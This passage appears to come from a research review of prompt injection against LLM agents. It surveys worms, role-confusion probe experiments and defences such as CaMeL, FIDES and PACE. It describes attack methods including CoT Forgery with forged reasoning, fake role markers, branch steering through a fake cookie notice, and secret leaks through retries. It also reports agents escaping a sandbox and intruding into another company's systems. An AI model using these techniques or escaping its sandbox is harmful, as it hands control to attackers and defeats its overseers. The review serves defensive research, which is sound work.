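| Forum posts meant to sway AI answers about supplements | Forum moderators | Attempts |
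| No sandbox in any of 50 OpenClaw configurations | Zhang and colleagues, university researchers | Exposure to attack |

Vendors have a commercial reason to look for threats and publicise them, though the independent evidence also suggests that people are trying such attacks. None of these counts shows what share of the pages or messages that agents read contain hostile text. The 50 configurations came from public GitHub files, and owners who publish their settings may be less careful than others.

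Agents can exchange messages in public on a large scale. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that self-identified OpenAI agents posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki in six weeks, but this was probably internal testing and not an outside attack.

### Is this a catastrophic risk?

Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, imagines an attacker who collects email addresses for months and waits to strike until most people have AI reading their mail. The attack would reach a huge number of agents before anyone could respond. The scenario depends on a forecast about how people will use AI, but the experiments support parts of it by showing that agents can pass on hostile text and that the same attack often works on different models.

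Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so testing them one at a time isn't enough. They call their work anticipatory and say the threats they describe are not yet widely observed.

The potential damage depends on what the agents control. Cross describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents from an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their sandbox and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about four and a half days. No outsider had manipulated them, so the incident is evidence of what agents can do to other people's computers but not of how easily an attacker could direct them. There is less evidence about machinery, because researchers have attacked robots one at a time and none of the worm experiments included robots.

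The best-supported argument against a catastrophe is that attacks on the strongest models rarely succeed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, although direct injection is a different attack. A low success rate protects better against attacks that spread from agent to agent than against a single source that many agents read. It can make a worm die out, but it can't stop a widely read page from hijacking some of its readers.

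People may also notice an attack. Cohen and colleagues point out that stolen data would be visible in the draft email, and Zhang and colleagues expect that people watching a group chat would sometimes intervene. Neither experiment tested this, and human oversight would help less if users let their agents send replies without review.

Experience with ordinary fraud and computer failures suggests that many harmful actions can be reversed. Banks can freeze some transfers, and companies can restore deleted files from backups. But cryptocurrency payments are generally final, and an injury caused by a machine can't be undone in the same way. Least privilege can also cap the loss from each agent, as in an OpenAI example that limits the refunds a support agent may give. But a limit on each agent doesn't cap the total loss. If 10,000 hijacked agents each paid out $50, the company would lose $500,000.

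Finally, agents run on different software, which should slow a worm down. AgentWorm did not work on Hermes Agent, another agent program, until the researchers adapted it. Its success rate was then 57%, compared with 91% for the similar attack on OpenClaw. However, in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) got a worm to spread between different agent programs without adapting it. They tested only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported that both always complied, but did not give the number of trials. Their result shows that different software does not guarantee safety, particularly if the agents use the same few models.

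## Does the model know who is speaking? The role confusion experiments

The worms spread because agents obeyed text written by other agents. An agent that could reliably tell where instructions came from could have read the same messages without acting on them. The application marks each message with a role tag that shows its source, so the model's input already contains this information. In 2026, researchers examined models' internal activity and found that several models treat text that sounds like a user's as if a user had written it, whatever its tag.

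### Ranking instructions by source

Developers use an instruction hierarchy to try to teach models where text comes from. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were easy to hijack because they gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. Their hierarchy ranks system messages above user messages and puts tool outputs at the bottom.

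"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first, a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, was split into separate instructions at different ranks, and the model was trained to respond as it would to the whole request. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and the model was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests.

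A later OpenAI project, described by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, gives a formal version of the rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. Taken literally, this rule would let a web page add any task that nobody had forbidden. For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox could also forward it to a stranger without breaking the user's instruction. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the model should ignore every instruction in a search result or other tool output, but their training examples of such instructions came only from web browsing.

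Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that kept revising its messages. Paid testers, who could also adapt their attacks, then succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% against the original model, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version. But when the researchers trained another attacker model against that version, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

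### Perceiving a role and memorising attacks

Suppose an agent reads a web page that tells it to upload a file of passwords, and it refuses. It may have refused because the command came from a web page, or because requests to upload password files resemble attacks in its training data. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls the first role perception and the second attack memorisation. A test that counts only refusals can't distinguish them.

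Role perception should carry over to new channels, unlike memorised attacks. If a model reliably recognises that text came from a tool, it can apply the same rule to web pages, calendar entries and tools that didn't exist when it was trained, however an attacker words the command. A model that has memorised attacks can only recognise ones similar to those it has seen. It may also refuse legitimate requests from its own user, such as a request to upload a configuration file.

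### How a role probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers.

Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five kinds of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They ran all 1,250 versions through the model and trained a probe to identify the role from the activations for the passage, leaving out those for the tags. Since the passage was the same under every tag, the probe could only distinguish the roles by the tags' effect on the activations. Ordinary conversations would not have worked as training data, because user messages have user tags and also sound like users, so the probe might have learned the style instead of the tags.

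For each layer they studied, they fitted a linear classifier that gives the probability of role r for a token with activations h,

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where the weights w and constants b are learned from the wrapped passages and the sum runs over all the roles. They call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought". They then applied the probe to real conversations without training it any further.

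### What the probes found

The first test used a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, so the probe worked on real dialogue. When the researchers removed all the tags, the same reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85%, with a Userness of only 2%.

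This was a single conversation, but a larger test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags, as if the messages had come from a web page.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Toolness with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
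| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded strongly to style, which suggests that the models represent tags and style in much the same way. That would be unsurprising, because the two nearly always agree in training data. Ye and colleagues call this result role confusion, meaning that text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

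### From confusion to successful attacks

To test whether this matters for security, the researchers developed an attack called CoT Forgery, which adds text that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is acceptable. The attack succeeded on about 60% of 313 harmful requests typed by a user, averaged across six OpenAI models, compared with 0% to 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. To test it from the environment, the researchers hid commands in 100 web pages telling models to steal a file. Most models obeyed at most 2% of these commands, though gpt-oss-20b obeyed 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

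The forged text's success depended much more on its style than on the quality of its argument. Justifications as irrelevant as the colour of the user's shirt worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When another model reworded the text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary planted instructions, without forged reasoning. They placed one fixed command to steal a file inside 212 different wrappers, some of which attributed it to the user, and made 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b. They then measured the Userness of the command itself. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Higher Userness still predicted success after they accounted for the role each wrapper assigned to the command.

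### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model acts on it. A wrapper that raises Userness might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. The link between probe scores and successful attacks comes from gpt-oss-20b alone, although the researchers probed four models.

Steering is a more direct test. Researchers add or subtract a chosen direction in the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) did this with the direction that separates user text from tool text. In gpt-oss-20b, this changed how often attacks succeeded, which supports Ye and colleagues' account. In a version of Qwen3-30B, it made no difference, and Userness didn't predict attack success either. Steering along another direction, derived from cases where the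 model did or didn't obey planted instructions, did change the outcome. Russinovich concludes that role confusion is a "model-specific correlate" of obeying such instructions.

He also found a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones very well, but steering along it had no effect. Attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time with steering and 30.3% without. An accurate probe can therefore detect a consequence of the model's decision rather than its cause.

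Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied a related direction in Qwen-2.5-7B, which separates commands the user wants carried out from commands the user only wants summarised. They took two prompts, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and transferred only the component along this direction from one to the other:

h′ = h + [d · (h_D − h)] d.

Here h and h_D are the activations of the prompt under test and the other prompt, and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. At layers 18 to 22, transferring the component along d switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases, whereas transferring everything else switched it in 4% to 7%. At layers 8 to 16, transferring the component never switched the choice, even though a probe could already read the role before the late layers. The direction therefore affects the choice of tool, but the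 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of role, because the two prompts differed in the tool they needed rather than in who was speaking.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives examples in which steering a model along one direction moved it towards obeying the system message or the user, depending on the sign of the steering. Strong steering also distorted some of the answers.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probe to two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. As role confusion predicts, the probe was better at distinguishing successful attacks from harmless text than at distinguishing failed attacks from it. But some attacks succeed for other reasons. The paper also cites Dong and colleagues' study of 634 cases in which a probe had correctly flagged a planted instruction. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and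 still did nothing to avoid it, so better role perception might not have helped.

### Do newer models perceive roles better?

Ye and colleagues conclude that models currently resist attacks by memorising them. They attacked both open and closed models, but their probe results come from four open ones, because outsiders can't probe closed models. Attacks on closed models have since become less successful, with success rates of a few percent or less in many tests. The best evidence on newer models is behavioural and comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026).

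The researchers point out that identifying the true source of a message should be easy. Most models' software marks the start of each message with a special token that nobody can type. If a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary tokens. A model only needs to find the last genuine marker and read the role next to it, which even a two-layer transformer could do. But on ordinary training data, guessing from style or accepting anything that looks like a marker gives the right answer nearly every time, so training doesn't force a model to learn the correct rule.

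The researchers tested attacks that imitated both a user's style and the markers. They gave each task twice, once from the user and once planted in a tool's output, because a model may refuse a harmful task even when its own user asks for it. The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks in one part of AgentDojo.

| Model | Asked by the user | Planted in a tool's output | Planted rate as a share of user rate |
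|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests, but in this experiment it obeyed a forged user about as often as a real one, while Opus 4.8 distinguished more between the two. In a second test, the attacker's tasks were as harmless as the user's, so the model could not reject them for looking dangerous. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

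These results suggest that much of the recent improvement comes from models recognising suspicious requests, and that role perception has improved less. Deployed products may fail less often than the models did here, because the researchers let the attacker insert any characters into a tool's output, and many tools would filter or alter them. The attacks also targeted role perception specifically, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models handle cruder impersonation.

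Another experiment qualifies the claim that style overrides everything else. The researchers asked models whether a given snippet came from a tool, and tried to mislead them with either style alone or fake markers around neutral text. Style alone rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by style. This helps explain why fake messages and fake markers were among the attacks that transferred best between models in the Arena, since an attack that combines them exploits both weaknesses.

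Training the model to resist one weakness did little to fix the other. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style, its accuracy with fake markers rose to only 36.2%. Training it to resist fake markers did not improve its resistance to misleading style. Both versions did very well on new examples of the attack they had been trained on, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the problem was solved.

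### Building the separation into the model

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model can't block every planted instruction if it represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces a separation between them. It compares this design to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, where an attacker can sometimes get data to run as a program. Several groups have tried to add such a separation.

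*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Normally a word has the same embedding in a user's request and on a web page. ASIDE splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, so the model can reuse most of what it has learned. It also marks every data token as data from the start, and an attacker can't undo this by choosing different words.

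The researchers then trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions that contained no attacks. On one set of planted instructions, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on a harder set from 45.6% to 28.1%. An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings instead of rotating them, made little difference on average. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the planted text ordinary instruction embeddings, and the model followed it almost twice as often.

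ASIDE's tests involved a single exchange without tools. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, added it to gpt-oss-20b, the model largely lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of AgentDojo's tasks. Their own method leaves the embeddings alone and changes attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. If a head gives token j a score of sⱼ, its new weight is

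wⱼ = gⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ gₖ exp(sₖ),

where gⱼ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the token is trusted. Suppose a head would give a user's request and a planted instruction equal weight. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the planted instruction's share falls from 50% to 9%. Each head learns its own gates, so some can stop taking orders from a web page while others continue to read it for facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, this adds only 46,080 numbers to train.

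To test the method, the researchers trained a language model to write attacks against each version of a target model. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the original gpt-oss-20b, 85% against a version trained with the SecAlign method and 10% against the version with gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. A fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark had never succeeded against any of the three versions of gpt-oss-20b, so a test using only those attacks would have made them look equally safe.

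Role probes also showed that the gates made gpt-oss-20b more accurate at recognizing tool outputs as tool outputs, and lowered the Userness of planted commands. This is better evidence of improved role perception than a low attack rate alone. However, an attacker with full access to the model could still reach a 50% success rate by using about three times as much computing power. Llama's completion rate on one benchmark of changing tasks also fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. In another test, the share of cases in which gpt-oss-20b warned the user about planted instructions fell from 11% to 3%, so a model that ignores an attack may also fail to report it.

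Two other methods work on a model's activations while it is running. Edelman and colleagues use role probes to detect attacks. Because the application always knows a message's true role, it can flag any tool output that the probes classify as user text. The probes were trained on conversations made of random tokens and separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly, but they can detect only attacks that impersonate someone. Russinovich's method subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of every tool output. On five open models, it reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%.

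All these methods need someone to label the text correctly, so they don't help with commands in text that a user pastes in. Strict separation also makes it harder for the agent to follow a README file when the user wants it to.

Russinovich's method was weakest against attacks that changed only a detail of the agent's task, such as the account number in a payment. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 13 of 18 such cases, and in all 18 with no defence. The model often copied the planted sentence into its own reasoning and later used the value from there. A label on the original document did not cover that copy, which was part of the model's own output. Russinovich recommends checking where each value in a tool call came from, which CaMeL does with ordinary software outside the model.

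## Tracking sources outside the model: CaMeL

CaMeL uses ordinary software to record where each value came from and checks that record before every tool call. It does not depend on a model recognising untrusted text, so a planted instruction can fool a model without giving the attacker control of the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues presented this Google DeepMind system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL combines a design with two language models, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, with information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

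### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), a privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads anything from outside. Emails and web pages go to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, stores the quarantined model's output in variables and gives the privileged model only their names. To summarise an email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it into one variable, store the quarantined model's summary in a second, and display that summary to the user, all without seeing the text of either.

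Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It was complicated to build, and it treated everything the user entered as trustworthy, so hostile text that a user pasted in would go straight to the privileged model.

Debenedetti and colleagues found another weakness. The quarantined model can't choose actions, but it supplies values for them, such as the recipient's address for an email. A planted instruction can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will use that address without seeing it.

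Information-flow control deals with this second problem by attaching a label to every piece of data and updating the labels as the program combines data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace the method to work by Fenton in 1974 and Denning in 1976. If a program computes z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

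readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Anyone who could have influenced x or y could have influenced z, and only people allowed to read both x and y may read z. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carl may read one report, and Bob, Carl and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both.

### Sending Bob a document

The CaMeL paper's main example is a user who wants to send Bob a document he asked for at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. From this request alone, the privileged model writes a plan in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

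```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined_model("the document Bob wants", notes)
file = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the plan line by line and labels each value. Suppose the user, an outside consultant and Bob can all read and edit the notes, but only the user and Bob can read the document.

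| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | User, Bob, consultant | User, Bob, consultant |
| Address and title | User, Bob, consultant | User, Bob, consultant |
| File | User, Bob, consultant (through the title) | User, Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the call itself and the labels of its arguments. Suppose the email policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. Bob is a permitted reader, so the email goes out.

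Suppose the consultant adds a line to the notes telling AI systems to forward the user's whole mailbox. The quarantined model reads this line, but the privileged model never does. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no email tool, and the plan contains no step for forwarding a mailbox.

A cleverer line might make the quarantined model return the consultant's address as Bob's. The plan would run as before until the last step, when the policy would deny the call because the consultant isn't allowed to read the file. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a version in which the system can also ask the user to approve an unfamiliar address.

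The consultant could still change the title, so that Bob receives a different document he is allowed to read. A stricter policy could require both the address and the title to come from the user. This would stop the attack, but it would also block the user's honest request, which left both details to the notes.

These checks enforce least privilege separately for each call. The agent can use email throughout the task, but it can send this file only to people entitled to read it. CaMeL stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but its capabilities are labels on data rather than permissions to use a file, as Hardy's are.

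The separation can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that runs the privileged model would never see the notes.

### Noninterference

The ideal behind information-flow control is noninterference, which means that untrusted inputs can't change protected outcomes. In the notation of the threat model, where an agent A receives a request q in an environment e, this requires

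protected(A(q, t(e))) = protected(A(q, e))

for every change t that an attacker can make to the untrusted parts of e. "Protected" picks out the outcomes that matter, such as who receives money. A matching condition for secrets requires that changing a secret leaves everything an outsider can see unchanged. Because language models are partly random, the two sides must have the same probabilities rather than be identical in every run.

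CaMeL provides only part of this. The privileged model writes the plan from q, so untrusted text can't add a tool call the plan doesn't contain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Policies can also keep untrusted or private values out of particular calls. But untrusted data can still affect which planned branches the agent takes, as well as any argument the policies don't cover. Debenedetti and colleagues did not prove a general security theorem for their interpreter, and they described formalising it as a "crucial direction" for further work.

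Full noninterference may be too strict for everyday use. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that it would essentially forbid an agent that had read anything secret from making any call with publicly visible effects. For example, after reading the user's calendar, an agent could not look up a train on a public website, because the search might reveal something about the calendar.

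### What the protection costs

The revised CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers have since measured larger drops in task completion.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies switched off and on. The table shows their results for two models. Some runs with attacks did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

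| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

The policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped the few attacks that had succeeded without them. This test probably understates the policies' value, because CaMeL could block most of the attacks without them. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would focus on manipulating the values in the planned calls, where the policies matter more.

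*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The original CaMeL paper reported 77%, so the result seems to depend heavily on the setup.

Writing the plan in advance makes agents complete fewer tasks, even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss from planning in advance may therefore shrink as models improve, since better models are better at anticipating what a tool will return.

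*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons treat the two kinds of agent differently. When a policy blocks a legitimate call, the defended agent fails the task, although in practice it could ask the user for approval. The undefended agent acts freely, although many real products make users confirm consequential actions. The paper proposes counting how many approvals an agent needs to complete its tasks. Labels reduce that number, because the agent has to ask only about calls that the software can't clear.

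### Leaks through branches and retries

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak from CaMeL despite its labels. The first involves a branch that the program doesn't take, a problem that Fenton described in 1974. When a secret determines whether a branch runs, CaMeL marks the variables that change in that branch as secret. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the branch never runs, so the variable keeps its public label. A later email that depends on the variable then reveals that the balance is high.

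An outside attacker can't write such a plan directly, because the privileged model doesn't read the attacker's text. The leak is more likely to matter if the privileged model happens to write one itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who built their own system on CaMeL's interpreter, accept the criticism. They say the flaw is in how the interpreter tracks labels, not in the design, but concede that their system inherits it until someone fixes it.

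The second leak comes from retries. When a plan fails, an ordinary loop outside the interpreter starts another attempt and doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 such answers are enough to identify it (2¹⁴ = 16,384). Peters-Gill and colleagues avoid this leak by not retrying failed plans.

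*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes another indirect channel, a loop that reads a secret number and fetches a harmless web page that many times. The page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the access log, although no call contains it.

Garby and colleagues' own answer is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which the interpreter labels everything, including the conversation with the model and any code the model writes. They proved, with a computer-checked proof, that it satisfies a form of noninterference. The exception is that a secret may still affect whether a program finishes. If the program fails to finish with probability d₀ for one value of the secret and d₁ for another, then the total variation distance between what an observer sees in the two cases is at most

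(d₀ + d₁) / 2.

For example, if the failure rates are 4% and 6%, the probability of any observation can differ by at most five percentage points between the two cases.

To handle retries, their agent tests its plan in an artificial copy of the environment until the plan works, before running it in the real one. With labels enforced throughout, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL without policies. However, the privileged model can write exceptions into the plan that mark chosen untrusted data as trusted. When the researchers removed these exceptions, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

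### Steering among permitted branches

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still influence which steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for every situation in advance. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that the agent never used. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

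Many of these plans include a step for closing cookie notices. In one attack, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model located the fake notice, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website without departing from the plan.

It is hard to write a policy for clicks because the same click can close a notice, delete a file or open a hostile site, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues considered two checks: comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and having a second model confirm the click's target. They also designed an attack against each check, so the checks make it harder to steer the agent but don't rule it out.

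Branch steering doesn't violate control-flow integrity, but it violates noninterference. The harm it can do depends on what the plan permits. If the plan is to pay an invoice when the quarantined model's output indicates that the manager has approved it, the attacker only needs to change that output from no to yes.

Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked the team to send a coworker a summary of job applications. A planted instruction in the applications database ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

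Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL should also hinder agent worms, though the researchers did not test that.

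### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Some requests can't be turned into a complete plan in advance. A user who asks an agent to do everything on today's to-do list wants the list to determine what the agent does. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of those involving the messaging service Slack as depending on data in this way, compared with 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its office tasks.

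These are also the tasks that attackers exploit most easily. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model kept revising. The attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action open than when they named an action and left only its details to the content.

The privileged model sometimes finds an unsafe way to follow open-ended instructions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The model wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file, so the file's author effectively controlled the agent. CaMeL's policies could still block the calls, but separating the two models no longer helped.

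FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible than CaMeL. It chooses one action at a time. Like CaMeL, it normally hides untrusted values in variables, but its planner may also read them. If it does, the software marks the whole conversation as untrusted and from then on blocks consequential calls unless the policies permit them.

The design also lets the planner read a limited answer drawn from untrusted data. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry created if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The planner has a quarantined model answer yes or no, reads only that answer, and then has the quarantined model pass the details directly to the calendar tool. A yes or no can't contain a planted command, but a false answer can still do harm if the question is whether a payment has been approved.

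On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none against FIDES with policies. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, FIDES 50%, and an ordinary agent with the same policies but no hidden variables 42%. The researchers did not use the yes-or-no feature in this test. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, which was better at using the variables.

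FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means it blocks direct flows of secret data to people who shouldn't have it. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about that data.

Kolluri and colleagues later extended FIDES so that users can endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. A to-do list with ten items then needs one confirmation instead of ten. On AgentDojo, this change cut total confirmations by a factor of up to 1.9. Each confirmation also becomes more consequential, because a user who endorses the list without reading it also authorises any item an attacker has added.

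### Writing the policies

Someone has to decide which sources and readers each tool should accept. Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining these policies as a limitation of CaMeL, along with the risk that users tire of approving actions. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that a firm with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and contradictory rules. They suggest three levels of checks. The agent could read non-sensitive data after a basic check, would need confirmation to use untrusted values in changes to the user's own files, and would need stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

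CaMeL also checks its policies against only one call at a time, just before the agent makes it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only when the agent reaches the disconnection, by which time it may have spent a long time analysing the alert. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan before the agent starts and, if it finds a violation, asks the privileged model to repair the plan. It can also enforce requirements that cover a whole task, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. Checking the plan first avoids wasted work, but people still have to choose the right rules.

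*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives much of each task's authority from the user's request instead. Its software turns the request into permissions limited by such things as purpose, resources, budget and expiry date. Nothing the model reads or writes can extend these permissions. For the finance manager's invoice, the permission might cover one payment to the supplier, up to the amount owed, before the end of the day.

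PACE lets the model read everything and runs two checks just before each tool call. One traces recorded paths from untrusted or confidential data to the call and can propose blocking the call. The other compares the call's effects with the permissions. PACE suits agents that use third-party tools because it accounts for hostile text in a tool's description. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so its guarantees would not cover the poisoned description in the WhatsApp demonstration.

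| | CaMeL | FIDES | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Once, before reading any outside content | Step by step, with untrusted values hidden by default | Step by step, with all content visible |
| Check before a call | Sources and readers of the arguments | Labels on the arguments and on the conversation behind the call | Recorded data paths, and effects compared with the request |
| Tasks that depend on what the agent reads | Only if the plan covers the possibilities | Possible, but reading untrusted text restricts later actions | Possible within the permissions |
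| Main gap in the guarantee | Branch steering and indirect leaks | What an observer can infer from the agent's choices | Paths and effects that the software doesn't record |

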